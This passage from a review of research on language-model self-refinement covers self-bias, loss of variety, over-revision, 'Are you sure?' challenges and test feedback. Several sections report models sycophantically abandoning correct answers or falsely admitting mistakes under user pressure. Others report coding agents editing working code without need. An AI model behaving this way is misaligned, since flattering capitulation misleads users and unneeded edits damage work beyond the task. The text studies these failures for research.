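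"Please re-answer" did better than a request for criticism on other tasks, but the two did about equally well on programming. When asked for criticism, Qwen3 sometimes became less accurate on AIME as the chain went on. The request for criticism therefore didn't improve results enough to justify its extra text.

Gu and colleagues matched the number of solutions but not the number of tokens. The sequential attempts involved less thinking, so lower compute could explain some of the gap. The researchers tested three other explanations.

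Gu and colleagues checked whether parallel sampling wins only because a vote or a test picks the answer, by applying the same rules to sequential attempts. On AIME, voting made the sequential results steadier but no better, and it sometimes lowered accuracy when there were few attempts. On programming problems, picking by tests recovered correct programs that later attempts had spoiled, which narrowed the gap with parallel sampling but didn't close it.

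The most informative version used a perfect selector, which picks a right answer whenever there is one. The gap remained and sometimes grew. A perfect selector removes differences in how well the methods choose, so the sequential chains must have contained a right answer less often. If a model is right 30% of the time, eight independent attempts include at least one right answer 94% of the time (1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.94), while eight copies of the same attempt include one only 30% of the time.

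The gap doesn't seem to come from earlier solutions making the prompt longer and so harder to reason over. It remained when prompts included only the latest solution, which made them barely longer than the original question prompts. Gu and colleagues also put unrelated code files before the programming problems and had Gemini 2.5 Flash solve the problems from scratch. It solved 62.2% with no extra text and 63.2% with about 32,000 tokens of it. When only the best of eight programs counted, it scored 77.8% in both cases.

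This direct test makes length alone an unlikely cause for that model. It doesn't show that long prompts are always harmless, because unrelated code is easy to ignore and the models had no limit on their thinking. With a small token window, as in the debate experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, earlier text also leaves less room for reasoning.

The remaining explanation is that an earlier solution makes the model less likely to try a different approach. To measure this, Gu and colleagues converted each solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated the cosine similarity between pairs of solutions, where 1 is the maximum. The table shows their results with one of the two models they used for the conversion.

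| Task and model | Separate attempts | Prompt with latest solution | Prompt with all solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.877 | 0.963 | 0.966 |
| Programming, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.839 | 0.902 | 0.904 |
| Programming, DeepSeek-trained Qwen 14B | 0.854 | 0.947 | – |
| Maths, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.916 | 0.946 | 0.945 |
| Maths, Qwen3-14B | 0.921 | 0.950 | 0.962 |
| Maths, DeepSeek-trained Qwen 14B | 0.867 | 0.920 | – |

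Sequential solutions were more alike in every case. The models also used fewer thinking tokens when the prompt included earlier solutions. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average fell to under 2,000 on programming problems when all earlier solutions were included. Some solutions were nearly copies of earlier ones. On an AIME question whose answer is 735, Qwen3-14B gave 147 in both its seventh and eighth attempts, with almost the same argument. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the same failing program in its fifth, seventh and eighth attempts, even though it received the error message each time.

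### What causes the loss of variety?

The similarity scores alone can't show whether similar solutions help cause the lower accuracy or just accompany the shorter thinking. A model that has already found the right answer should repeat it, so similarity isn't always a fault.

Gu and colleagues came closer to a causal test by putting earlier solutions into Gemini 2.5 Flash's prompt and sampling new programs from it. When they sampled only one program, adding more earlier solutions raised the score. When they sampled several, attempts without earlier solutions did better, and the extra programs helped less as the prompt included more earlier solutions.

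The models also received error messages from the hidden tests, so every wrong program had evidence against it. Sequential sampling then caught up with parallel sampling for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-trained model, but not for the 7-billion-parameter one. This fits the idea that models stay with a wrong solution unless something prompts them to try another. But the messages also contain information about the bug, so the improvement may not come from exploration alone.

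Gu and colleagues found induction heads in Qwen3-14B, which are parts of the network that match the current text to similar earlier text and help the model continue it in the same way. These heads attended to all the earlier solutions, right or wrong, which is a plausible mechanism for copying. But the researchers observed the heads without disabling them, so it isn't clear how much of the copying the heads cause.

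Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, provide stronger causal evidence. They had 11 reasoning models solve the same questions with and without wrong drafts in the prompt, and told the models to verify each draft before solving the problem. They kept only questions that strong open models got right only some of the time. The table shows accuracy with no draft and with one wrong draft, on 13 AIME 2025 questions and 653 Game of 24 puzzles.

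| Model | AIME 2025 | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 → 90.4 | – |
| GPT-5 | 87.5 → 81.7 | – |
| Nemotron-32B | 78.4 → 61.5 | 79.5 → 56.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 → 55.3 | 77.3 → 56.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 → 31.3 | 78.5 → 43.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 → 18.8 | 78.3 → 41.6 |

The open models lost a lot of accuracy. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost only a little, and on some other competition sets they lost none. With so few questions, it's hard to say how much a wrong draft affects these two models.

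A Game of 24 solution can be drawn as a tree, with the four numbers as its leaves and the arithmetic operations joining them. Cheng and colleagues counted the changes needed to turn one tree into another. New solutions were closer to the wrong draft when the draft was in the prompt than when it wasn't, so the models had reused part of the draft's structure.

Accuracy still fell on most tasks even when the prompt stated that the draft was wrong and warned against copying it. Nvidia's Nemotron models recovered when they recognised the error themselves, and sometimes did better than without a draft, but GPT-OSS-20B stayed far below its normal accuracy even when it recognised the error.

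These figures overstate the harm in an ordinary loop, where many drafts are right and a right draft usually helps. So Cheng and colleagues also let GPT-OSS-20B refine its own answers, whether right or wrong. Its accuracy gradually fell over the rounds, while the accuracy of a vote over separate solutions steadily rose.

Cleaning up the draft helped some models. In one method, the model wrote a plan without seeing the draft, then kept only the draft steps that seemed correct and useful. On questions from the HMMT 2025 competition, this raised Nemotron-32B to 92.0%, above the 80.4% it scored with no draft. GPT-OSS-20B reached 45.8%, below its 58.6% with no draft. The method at least doubles the compute required.

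### Can self-bias and loss of variety be told apart?

The experiments suggest that self-bias and loss of variety can each occur without the other. Cheng and colleagues used drafts from a few open models, so GPT-5 and Gemini were never given their own drafts. A preference for their own answers therefore can't explain why the drafts lowered their accuracy, especially when the drafts were labelled as wrong. In the experiment by Gu and colleagues, "Please re-answer" also didn't require the model to score anything. Conversely, the models that Chae and colleagues tested changed their scores because of a label, without writing a new answer that could resemble an old one.

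In a full refinement loop, self-bias is much harder to separate from loss of variety. When Mirzaei's models finished with the same accuracy as their first answers, they may have approved wrong answers or tried the problems again and repeated the same reasoning, and either would leave the score unchanged. Pan and colleagues' essay experiment suggests that the two can also interact, since a model inflated its scores when its prompt included the earlier conversation but not when it judged the same essay without it.

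An experiment could separate self-bias from loss of variety by independently varying whether the prompt calls the draft the model's own and whether the model can see the draft while it writes the next answer. If self-bias is the main problem, changing the label should help even if the model can still see the draft. If the draft itself restricts the next answer, hiding it should help regardless of the label. The studies here varied one or the other, but not both in the same loop.

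## Unneeded changes to correct answers

Self-bias can make a model keep a wrong answer, but a model can also change a correct one, especially when the prompt implies that something is wrong with it. These harmful changes are easiest to see in code, because unit tests show whether a program that used to work still does.

### Working programs and a second call

In *Two Calls Beat Five Agents*, Prajapati and Mohite (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B answer each question and then check its answer in a second call. On 500 GSM8K problems, the model corrected 5 wrong answers in the second call and changed 1 correct answer to a wrong one, which raised accuracy from 85.4% to 86.2%. On the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, it fixed 4 programs and broke 51, which lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 66.5%.

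High starting accuracy explains only part of this loss. After the first call, 156 programs worked and 8 failed. The second call broke a third of the working programs, so fixing all 8 failures would still have left a large loss. The length of the replies suggests another cause. On GSM8K, the second reply averaged 39 tokens, so the model mostly just confirmed its answer. On HumanEval, it averaged 807 tokens, compared with 452 for the first reply, because the prompt required the model to write out the final function even if it had found no bug.

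Prajapati and Mohite then made two changes. They added a check that skipped the second call if the first reply contained a complete block of code. They also let the model reply "CORRECT" and told it to rewrite the program only if it found a specific bug. To separate the two changes, they tested several combinations:

| Instruction in the second call | Check on the first reply | Fixed | Broken | Accuracy |
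|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always write out the function | none | 4 | 51 | 66.5% |
| Always write out the function | skips 163 of 164 | 0 | 1 | 94.5% |
| Rewrite only for a specific bug | skips 163 of 164 | 0 | 0 | 95.1% |
| Check for errors, no required rewrite | none | 2 | 0 | 96.3% |

The paper calls the check a confidence gate, but a complete block of code is weak evidence that the code works. The check prevented the loss by turning revision off almost entirely. Removing the required rewrite prevented the loss without the check, and it also let the model fix two programs. Even then, the two calls only matched the 96.3% the model scored with a single direct prompt.

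The paper attributes the 51 failures to new bugs but doesn't sort them by type. Some may be formatting problems, such as code that the testing program extracted incorrectly.

Adding text to the prompt can also make revision break more correct answers, even when the instruction stays the same. Reitich had Llama 3.2 write programs for 960 short Python tasks, then revise the 357 that passed their unit tests. Plain revision broke 28 of them. When the prompt also included a helper text written by Mistral, revision broke 100. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, since 83 programs broke only with the helper text and 11 broke only without it.

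This experiment left out the 603 programs that had failed, so it could only show whether revision broke working programs. Revision with the helper text would still raise the overall pass rate if it fixed more than 100 of those failed programs, about one in six. The quality of the added text probably matters too. In Reitich's arithmetic experiment, Llama 3.2 solved 83.8% of the problems alone but only 67.4% after reading solutions by Mistral, which solved 34.6% alone.

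### Repeated searches for bugs

*If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026) tested what happens when a model keeps looking for bugs. The test used 800 C++ programs, some correct and some not, that people had submitted for 20 competitive programming problems. In each round, the model saw only the current program, without its earlier versions or the problem description. It either returned a whole corrected program or named the most important bug and replaced one passage.

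The table shows average repair and damage rates per round with greedy decoding. Programs that started out correct also have a repair rate, because the model could break them in one round and repair them in a later one.

| Model and type of edit | Started correct: repair | Started correct: damage | Started wrong: repair | Started wrong: damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one passage | 6.2% | 29.3% | 2.3% | 26.1% |
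| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whole program | 4.0% | 16.5% | 10.1% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one passage | 4.1% | 42.4% | 0.4% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, whole program | 1.6% | 9.9% | 1.9% | 6.3% |

The damage rate was higher than the repair rate in every case except Gemini's whole-program edits to programs that started out wrong. At a temperature of 0.7, the rates for whole-program edits were all below 2%, possibly because those runs lasted 100 rounds and many programs had stopped changing long before the end.

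Without a description of the problem, the models had to guess what each program was for, which probably explains many of the missed repairs. It doesn't fully explain the damage to correct programs, because the prompt for one-passage edits stated that the program might have no bugs and told the model to write "None" if so. A similar option had protected the HumanEval programs, but there the model knew what each function was supposed to do.

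Some runs never settled on an answer. In one, Gemini changed a length from l − k + 1 to l − k, then changed it back in the next round, giving a confident explanation each time. It could not detect that it was undoing its own edit. In another, it reported a misplaced "break" statement and then supplied a replacement identical to the original code.

Wang-Lin and colleagues also looked for an internal cause of these edits. They asked Qwen whether programs contained a bug and had it answer only yes or no. They then averaged the activity in one layer of the network separately for programs where the model was more than 90% sure there was a bug and programs where it was more than 90% sure there was none. The difference between the two averages is a direction they could add to or subtract from the network's activity while the model worked.

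Subtracting this direction stopped the bug-fixing loop, so every correct program stayed correct and the model repaired none of the wrong ones. When it reviewed a program that printed "Hello, Word!", it wrote that the string was correct. Adding the direction instead made it write that a working "Hello, World!" program "is correct and contains a bug". The direction also changed how many problems the model counted in a separate task, so it seems to represent more than the yes-or-no reply.

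This is good evidence that an internal signal controls editing. But the researchers sorted the programs by the model's verdict rather than by whether they passed their tests, so the signal reflects that verdict. It can be active when there is no bug, and suppressing it prevents the model from fixing faulty programs as well as from breaking correct ones.

In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) found the same trade-off on multiple-choice questions. Lee steered Qwen3-4B's activations towards keeping its answer after a user challenged it. The share of right answers that the model abandoned fell from 6.1% to zero, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%.

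### Bug reports about code that already works

Newer models also make unneeded edits when they have a clear description of the problem and can run the code. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler et al., 2026) tested coding agents on 200 real bug reports for software that already contained the fix. Across five models, the agents changed the code in 35% to 65% of cases. These figures count any change to executable code other than tests, whether or not it did harm. The agents hadn't written the code themselves, so the study tests over-revision in general rather than self-refinement.

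Four prompts gave quite different results. The scores below are the percentages of cases in which the agent correctly left the code alone.

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0 | 60.5 |
| Edit the code to fix the bug | 56.5 | 36.5 |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5 | 47.5 |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or leave the code alone | 80.5 | 88.5 |

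Telling the agents to reproduce the bug helped only when the prompt also allowed them to do nothing. More reasoning hardly helped. GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at the lowest reasoning effort and 65.8% at the highest, a difference well within the margin of error. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that the agents learned to act because most of their training tasks required a change, but didn't test this.

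Permission to do nothing also made the agents more likely to leave broken code alone. In 150 other cases, the software contained a failed attempt at a fix. With only the bug report, Sonnet left this broken code alone 70.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 mini 77.3%. With the last prompt in the table, these figures rose to 81.3% and 93.6%. Both models had edited the broken code less often than the working code, although the two sets of cases weren't identical. The prompt made the agents less willing to edit, but they remained poor at telling when an edit was necessary.

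Models can also change too much when there is a real bug. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) tested repairs to 400 programs with planted bugs and found that models often rewrote more code than the repair required. Telling the models to preserve the original code reduced the unneeded changes.

### "Are you sure?"

A short challenge such as "Are you sure?" can test how easily a model changes its answer. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) had models classify texts and then challenged their answers. The models changed 46% of their answers on average across ten models and seven tasks, according to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026).

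In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked nine models 3,270 yes-or-no questions and followed each answer with "Are you sure? Think and answer again." Accuracy fell for every model. The last column below is calculated from their other figures. Changing a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question always corrects it, so the last two columns show how often each model changed its right answers and its wrong ones.

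| Model | Accuracy | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.7 → 78.1 | 7.9% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 84.1 → 79.2 | 11.3% | 29% |
| o1-preview | 83.6 → 78.7 | 13.2% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74.6 → 62.5 | 34.0% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 → 49.2 | 58.8% | 68% |

Llama 3.1 8B changed right answers almost as readily as wrong ones. The stronger models were more selective, but they started with so many right answers that they still lost more than they gained. Some models kept changing their answers when challenged repeatedly. Over ten rounds, GPT-3.5 changed its answer more than six times on 81.3% of the questions.

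Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that challenging the model's answer has much the same effect as telling it that it is wrong. They decoded the leading answer at each layer of Llama 3 8B and found very similar patterns after "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong." This evidence would be stronger if a neutral message had produced a different pattern, since any two short messages might look alike by this measure.

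The second explanation is prompt bias. The researchers removed parts of the prompt and measured how much less likely the model's final answer became. When a model abandoned a right answer, the challenge usually contributed more to the new answer than the question did. They suggest repeating the question after the challenge to bring the model's attention back to the task.

### Yielding and reconsidering

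A model may change its answer after "Are you sure?" because it yields to an apparent objection, or because it reconsiders and reaches a different conclusion. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) separated these causes by varying only the follow-up message. Qwen2.5-7B first answered 200 trivia questions and got 119 right.

| Follow-up message | Wrong answers repaired (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) |
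|---|---|---|
| Answer again, but keep your answer unless you are sure it was wrong | 0 | 5 |
| "Again, briefly." | 4 | 12 |
| A bare claim that the answer is wrong | 12 | 71 |
| A wrong answer, stated without criticism | 1 | 77 |

When the message contained neither an objection nor a suggested answer, the model changed few answers, so most of the 71 losses came from the objection rather than the second attempt. The model also adopted correct answers that the user supplied, which corrected 57 errors. But these were short factual answers, which gave the model little opportunity to reason.

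Gupta and colleagues also found that naming an answer raised the share of replies that agreed with the user, by 14 to 50 percentage points in three models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) compared eleven challenges, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately," and found that models gave in more often to the more aggressive ones.

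Lee tested whether more room for reasoning helps by telling models "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and letting them write up to either 96 or 1,024 tokens before giving a final answer. With the short limit, Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers on MMLU but changed 8.4% of its right answers to wrong ones, and accuracy fell by 1.3 points. With the long limit, it corrected 43.2% and spoiled 13.6%, and accuracy rose by 5.7 points. On a set of science questions, the longer limit more than doubled the share of wrong answers corrected, while the share of right answers spoiled stayed at 3.6%.

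This suggests that some studies of "Are you sure?" mostly measured models giving in because they had no space to reconsider. But it isn't good evidence that a challenge improves on chain-of-thought prompting, because Lee's models chose their first answer without writing any reasoning. Lee also didn't compare the challenge with a neutral request to answer again.

Reasoning didn't prevent every unneeded change. Even with the long limit, Qwen3-4B changed 11.3% of the correct answers it had given with at least 90% confidence.

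A model that apologizes doesn't always change its answer. Lee found that OLMo-2 7B, an open model, conceded to the user at the start of 80% of its replies but abandoned only 19.7% of its right answers. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports that Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions. This often-quoted figure counts admissions rather than changed answers, so Claude 1.3 may also have changed its answers much less often than it admitted mistakes.

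### How a model can both overrate and over-revise its work

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found both self-bias and over-revision in the same models, even though a model that overrates its answers would seem likely to keep them. They had Google's Gemma 3 12B choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then showed or hid its first answer and added advice from an invented second model, along with that model's supposed accuracy.

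When the advice was blank, Gemma never changed an answer it could see. When the advice contradicted its answer, Gemma changed 39% of the answers it could see and 85% of those it couldn't. Showing Gemma its own answer therefore made a change much less likely, as self-bias would predict.

But Gemma also gave too much weight to disagreement. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other option. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

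0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 63%,

so it should keep its answer. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence moved 2.58 times as far as this rule justifies, on average. In the example, that would take it down to about 37%, and the model would switch. When its answer was visible, it still overreacted by a factor of about two, after a correction for the boost from seeing the answer. It gave agreeing advice roughly the right weight. GPT-4o showed the same two tendencies.

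This may explain the mixed results in self-refinement. A prompt that asks for a score contains no objection, so nothing counters the model's preference for its own answer. A prompt that asks for faults produces a critique, which goes into the next prompt and may act like advice from someone who disagrees. GPT-4 could therefore rate its poor translations as nearly perfect and also reject almost all of its correct graph colourings. However, Kumaran and colleagues didn't test critiques that a model had written itself, and the two GPT-4 results came from different tasks.

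Prompt wording has the clearest effect. Models make more changes when they are told to write a new version, told that there is an error or shown another answer, and fewer when they are explicitly allowed to keep the original. Liu and colleagues recommend avoiding phrases such as "find the problem" and report gains from neutral prompts at temperature 0. But GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 lost accuracy with every neutral instruction that Huang and colleagues tried.

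How often revision spoils a correct answer also depends on the task. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o spoiled 11% of its right answers to yes-or-no questions, 22% of its working HumanEval programs and 77% of its successes in a multi-step text-based game. In the game, failed revisions often contained far more deliberation than successful attempts, and in some the model kept deliberating without acting.

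Differences between models are harder to explain. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B each changed more than half of their right answers after a challenge, while Llama 2 7B changed about a quarter. Mirzaei's smallest Qwen model approved all of its first answers, and ChatGPT approved nearly all of its maths solutions despite a prompt that implied they contained errors. Neither a model's size nor a prompt that suggests errors is enough to predict whether the model will tend to change right answers or approve wrong ones.

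The effect of extra reasoning is also uncertain. A longer reply helped Lee's models a great deal, but higher reasoning effort barely changed how often GPT-5.4 mini made unneeded edits. One possible reason is that Lee's models had done no reasoning before the challenge, whereas GPT-5.4 mini could already reason at its lowest setting. Another is that GPT-5.4 mini was responding to bug reports, and thinking more about how to fix a reported bug doesn't necessarily lead a model to check whether the bug exists.

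## Tasks and feedback that make refinement work

How well a model picks which answers to change depends partly on the task. Stav and colleagues looked for tasks that suit revision without outside help by testing five models on seven sets of problems:

- **SAT** (234 formulas). In Boolean satisfiability problems, the model has to make each variable true or false so that every clause of a formula holds.
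- **BIG-Bench Extra Hard** (about 900 questions). These reasoning questions form two sets, one with answer options and one without.
- **Humanity's Last Exam** (200 multiple-choice questions).
- **Hangman** (240 games) and **Wordle** (200 games). The model guesses a hidden word.
- **Codenames** (400 rounds). The model gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to three of the six words on a board.

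Each model answered at temperature 0, then reviewed its answer and either kept or replaced it. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard and Humanity's Last Exam, it wrote a critique in a separate call before deciding. The Wordle score runs from 0 for a failure to 1 for a correct first guess, and the Codenames score is the partner's right picks minus the wrong ones. The other scores are percentages. The Gemini Pro column combines two models. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro Preview partway through, so Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced it on Humanity's Last Exam, Hangman and Wordle.

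| Test set | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 34.6 → 65.0 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 60.7 → 82.9 | 97.0 → 100 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard, no options | 17.0 → 25.7 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 80.9 → 82.3 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard, options | 27.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 84.0 → 85.1 |
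| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.5 → 12.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 34.2 → 35.4 |
| Hangman | 34.2 → 35.8 | 42.9 → 43.8 | 42.5 → 51.7 | 46.7 → 48.8 | 55.8 → 58.3 |
| Wordle | 0.02 → 0.00 | 0.31 → 0.37 | 0.04 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.28 | 0.42 → 0.44 |
| Codenames | 1.18 → 1.22 | 0.99 → 0.89 | 0.95 → 1.03 | 1.20 → 1.29 | 1.89 → 2.07 |

Scores rose in 31 of the 35 pairings, and Stav and colleagues mark 19 of the gains as significant. The gains on SAT are by far the most consistent.

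### Answers that are easy to check

A SAT clause joins a few conditions with "or", such as "x1 is true, or x15 is true, or x19 is false", and is true if any condition is. One formula in the test has 19 variables and 40 clauses. There are more than half a million ways to set the variables, but checking each takes only 40 short steps.

The models used this well, repairing between half and all of their wrong answers and spoiling very few right ones. Mistral spoiled the most, with 5 of its 81 right answers (6%) becoming wrong, or 2.1% of all 234 formulas. The other four models together spoiled 2 of about 730 right answers.

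An easy check helps only if the model does it correctly. Graph colourings are also easy to check, but GPT-4 rejected nearly all of its correct ones. The newer models in this study may be better at checking. The prompt may also have helped, because it told them to verify each clause in writing before deciding. None of the review prompts told the model that the answer was its own, and the Wordle and Hangman prompts attributed the guess to another player. That could have reduced self-bias, but Stav and colleagues didn't test this.

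Some of the SAT gain could still come from reasoning the model could have done in its first answer. The first prompt included an instruction to analyse the formula, but only the second required a clause-by-clause check. A single prompt with both instructions might have scored as well in one call. This concern is stronger for BIG-Bench Extra Hard, where only the revision prompt encouraged step-by-step reasoning.

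On Humanity's Last Exam, both prompts asked for reasoning, but the gains there are weak evidence of error correction. DeepSeek first got 27 of the 200 questions right. Revision corrected 30 of its 173 wrong answers and spoiled 17 of the 27 right ones, a damage rate of 63%. The score still rose because the break-even condition is very easy to meet at 13.5% accuracy. Since revision didn't reliably preserve right answers, DeepSeek may mostly have been answering the questions again. Stav and colleagues mark the gain as significant, but a two-sided exact test on a split of 30 to 17 gives a p-value of about 0.08.

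Stav and colleagues tested whether checkable tasks generally gain more from revision, using the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Extra Hard. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rated each task from 1 to 100 for how easy its answers are to verify and how much reasoning it needs. A task's average gain from revision had a rank correlation of 0.65 with its verifiability rating and 0.54 with its reasoning rating.

| Task | Verifiability | Reasoning | Average gain |
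|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra puzzles (logic grids) | 36 | 97 | +16.2 |
| Object counting | 70 | 34 | +10.1 |
| Word sorting | 74 | 46 | +7.9 |
| Dyck languages (matching brackets) | 83 | 66 | +3.1 |
| Geometric shapes | 32 | 90 | −2.1 |
| Movie recommendation | 8 | 12 | −4.3 |

We would expect the correlation with reasoning if the gains came from late chain of thought, since tasks that need more reasoning suffer more when the first answer includes none. Late chain of thought could also partly explain the correlation with verifiability. Counting objects and sorting words are easy to check, but models also do both much better when they write out their steps. Among individual models, the correlation with verifiability was significant for Haiku, DeepSeek and Flash Lite and weak for Mistral and Gemini Pro.

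The word games have no single right move, and the results there are less consistent. Haiku changed 98.7% of its Codenames clues, which shows that its review wasn't selective, and its score fell. Stav and colleagues treat this as over-revision, but Flash Lite changed 85.0% of its clues and improved, so a high rate of change isn't harmful in itself. Mistral's Wordle score fell from 0.018 to 0.003 even though its recorded revision rate was 0.0%, so the drop probably shows how much scores vary between runs.

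Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with sampling more answers. On SAT, a short program can check any number of sampled answers, so the practical alternative to revision is to keep sampling until one passes.

### Feedback that names the faults

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *REFINEBENCH*, estimate that about a tenth of the queries in a large collection of real ChatGPT conversations asked the chatbot to improve a reply. Some users describe what they want changed, and others only ask for something better. Lee and colleagues built a benchmark to compare these two kinds of request.

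RefineBench has 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including essay questions from the California bar exam, humanities essays from South Korean university entrance tests, and maths and science questions. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items, such as whether an essay identifies the main phenomenon in a passage. For most problems, language models drafted the checklist from a reference answer and the researchers then edited it. GPT-4.1 marks each reply against the checklist, and its marks matched human ones 90% of the time. A reply passes only if it meets every item.

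A model has five turns, including its original answer. In unaided refinement, the prompt is to keep improving the reply, or to stop if there is "absolutely nothing left to refine". In guided refinement, the model receives the items its last reply failed, reworded as instructions. The table shows the percentage of problems passed.

| Model | First answer | Unaided, turn 5 | Guided, turn 2 | Guided, turn 5 |
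|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 76.4 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 64.8 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4 | 21.8 | 76.9 | 95.5 |
| o3-mini | 19.5 | 18.7 | 74.8 | 98.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 81.7 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 57.6 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 43.2 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 15.9 | 30.1 |

Without guidance, 20 of the 34 models passed fewer problems at the end than at the start. No model gained more than 2.6 points or lost more than 2.5. Passing requires meeting every item, which could hide partial improvement, but the share of items met also fell, from 67.9% to 64.2% for GPT-4.1 and from 44.8% to 34.5% for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote about 70% less reasoning after the first turn, and in most of what remained it concluded that its answer was fine.

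GPT-5 is an exception, because its share of items rose from 53.4% to 58.6%. But it started well below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 72.5%, even though the two passed almost the same number of problems. The 10,000-token limit may have cut off some of GPT-5's replies, in which case later turns would have recovered missing text.

One guided turn helped far more than four unaided ones. To find out why, Lee and colleagues added the whole checklist to the unaided prompt without marking which items the reply had failed. With this prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 75.8% of the problems by the fifth turn and Llama 3.1 70B passed 48.2%. In another test, models that received feedback on only half of the items fixed the faults identified in the feedback but still struggled with the others. Lee and colleagues conclude that models can refine their replies but can't identify what to fix.

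That is probably partly right, but some checklist items give answers as well as locating faults. One biology question asks which of eight numbered statements are fully correct, and an item on its checklist gives the answer, "1, 4, and 8". In a programming puzzle, the model has to choose between two operations, and an item gives the faster one. Models that receive such items are partly copying a solution.

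An essay checklist also lists what the examiners want, which the question may leave out. A model can omit a point because it wasn't told the point was required, much as the first prompt in CommonGen-Hard left out part of the task. A fairer test would also include the checklist in the first prompt, but Lee and colleagues didn't run one. Their results are strong evidence that models can follow specific feedback, but weaker evidence about how well models can repair a reasoning error when told only where it is.

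### Tests, tools and search

In programming, a computer can produce specific feedback without a checklist or a known solution. Running a program against tests shows whether it works, so a loop that stops as soon as the tests pass never damages a working program. A failed test also gives the model an input on which the program fails, which it may not have found by rereading its code. Because the result comes from running the code, it isn't affected by the misunderstanding that caused the bug.

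*Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) reports a typical success for refinement. Four models retried 32 problems that models had often failed, with error messages and failed tests in their prompts, and all four solved more than they had in a single attempt. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini kept improving from round to round, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini gained less. However, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the feedback from that of the extra attempts, because a model that retried several times without feedback would also have solved more.

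İşcan (2026) separated the two effects in *Falsification, Not Exposure*. The experiment tested three small code models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, on 290 model-problem pairs in which eight earlier programs had all failed. For each pair, the model made four new attempts under each of several prompts. A pair counted as solved if at least one attempt passed both the visible tests and a hidden set. The first two figures below are calculated from the reported differences.

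| Prompt for the new attempts | Solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Question and failed program | 8 |
| Question, failed program and generic comments | 11 |
| Question, failed program and real test results | 26 |
| Question only | 26 |

Seeing the failed program made the models much less likely to succeed, which fits the evidence that a wrong draft pulls later answers towards it. Real test results made up for that loss, but generic comments in the same format mostly didn't. Even with the test results, the models only did as well as when they started from scratch, which also requires less reading.

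These models are tiny and the problems were ones they had already failed eight times, so the tie may not hold elsewhere. In a small separate sample, the advantage of real results over generic comments reversed. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) also found that fresh attempts beat self-repair in small code models, with no detectable difference between real feedback and a placebo. In the older experiment by Olausson and colleagues, GPT-4's repairs sometimes beat fresh attempts. According to *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), the largest gains in that experiment came when a stronger model repaired a weaker model's drafts.

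How well refinement works also depends on the kind of failure. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) gave seven models raw error messages and found that assertion errors were the hardest to repair. An assertion error means the program ran but produced the wrong result. The message shows that the reasoning is faulty but not where, so the model still has to find the mistake.

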